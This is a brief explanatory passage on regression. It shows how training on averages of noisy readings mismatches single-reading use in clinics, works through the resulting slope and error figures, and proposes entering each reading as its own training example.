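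Averaging can also create a noise mismatch. Suppose each reading has noise of variance 1, and a team fits a model to averages of four readings. The training noise has variance 0.25, so the fitted slope is 0.8. If clinics then take a single reading, the error is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for a model fitted to single readings. The team can enter each of the four readings as a separate training example with the same target, which avoids the mismatch without discarding data.
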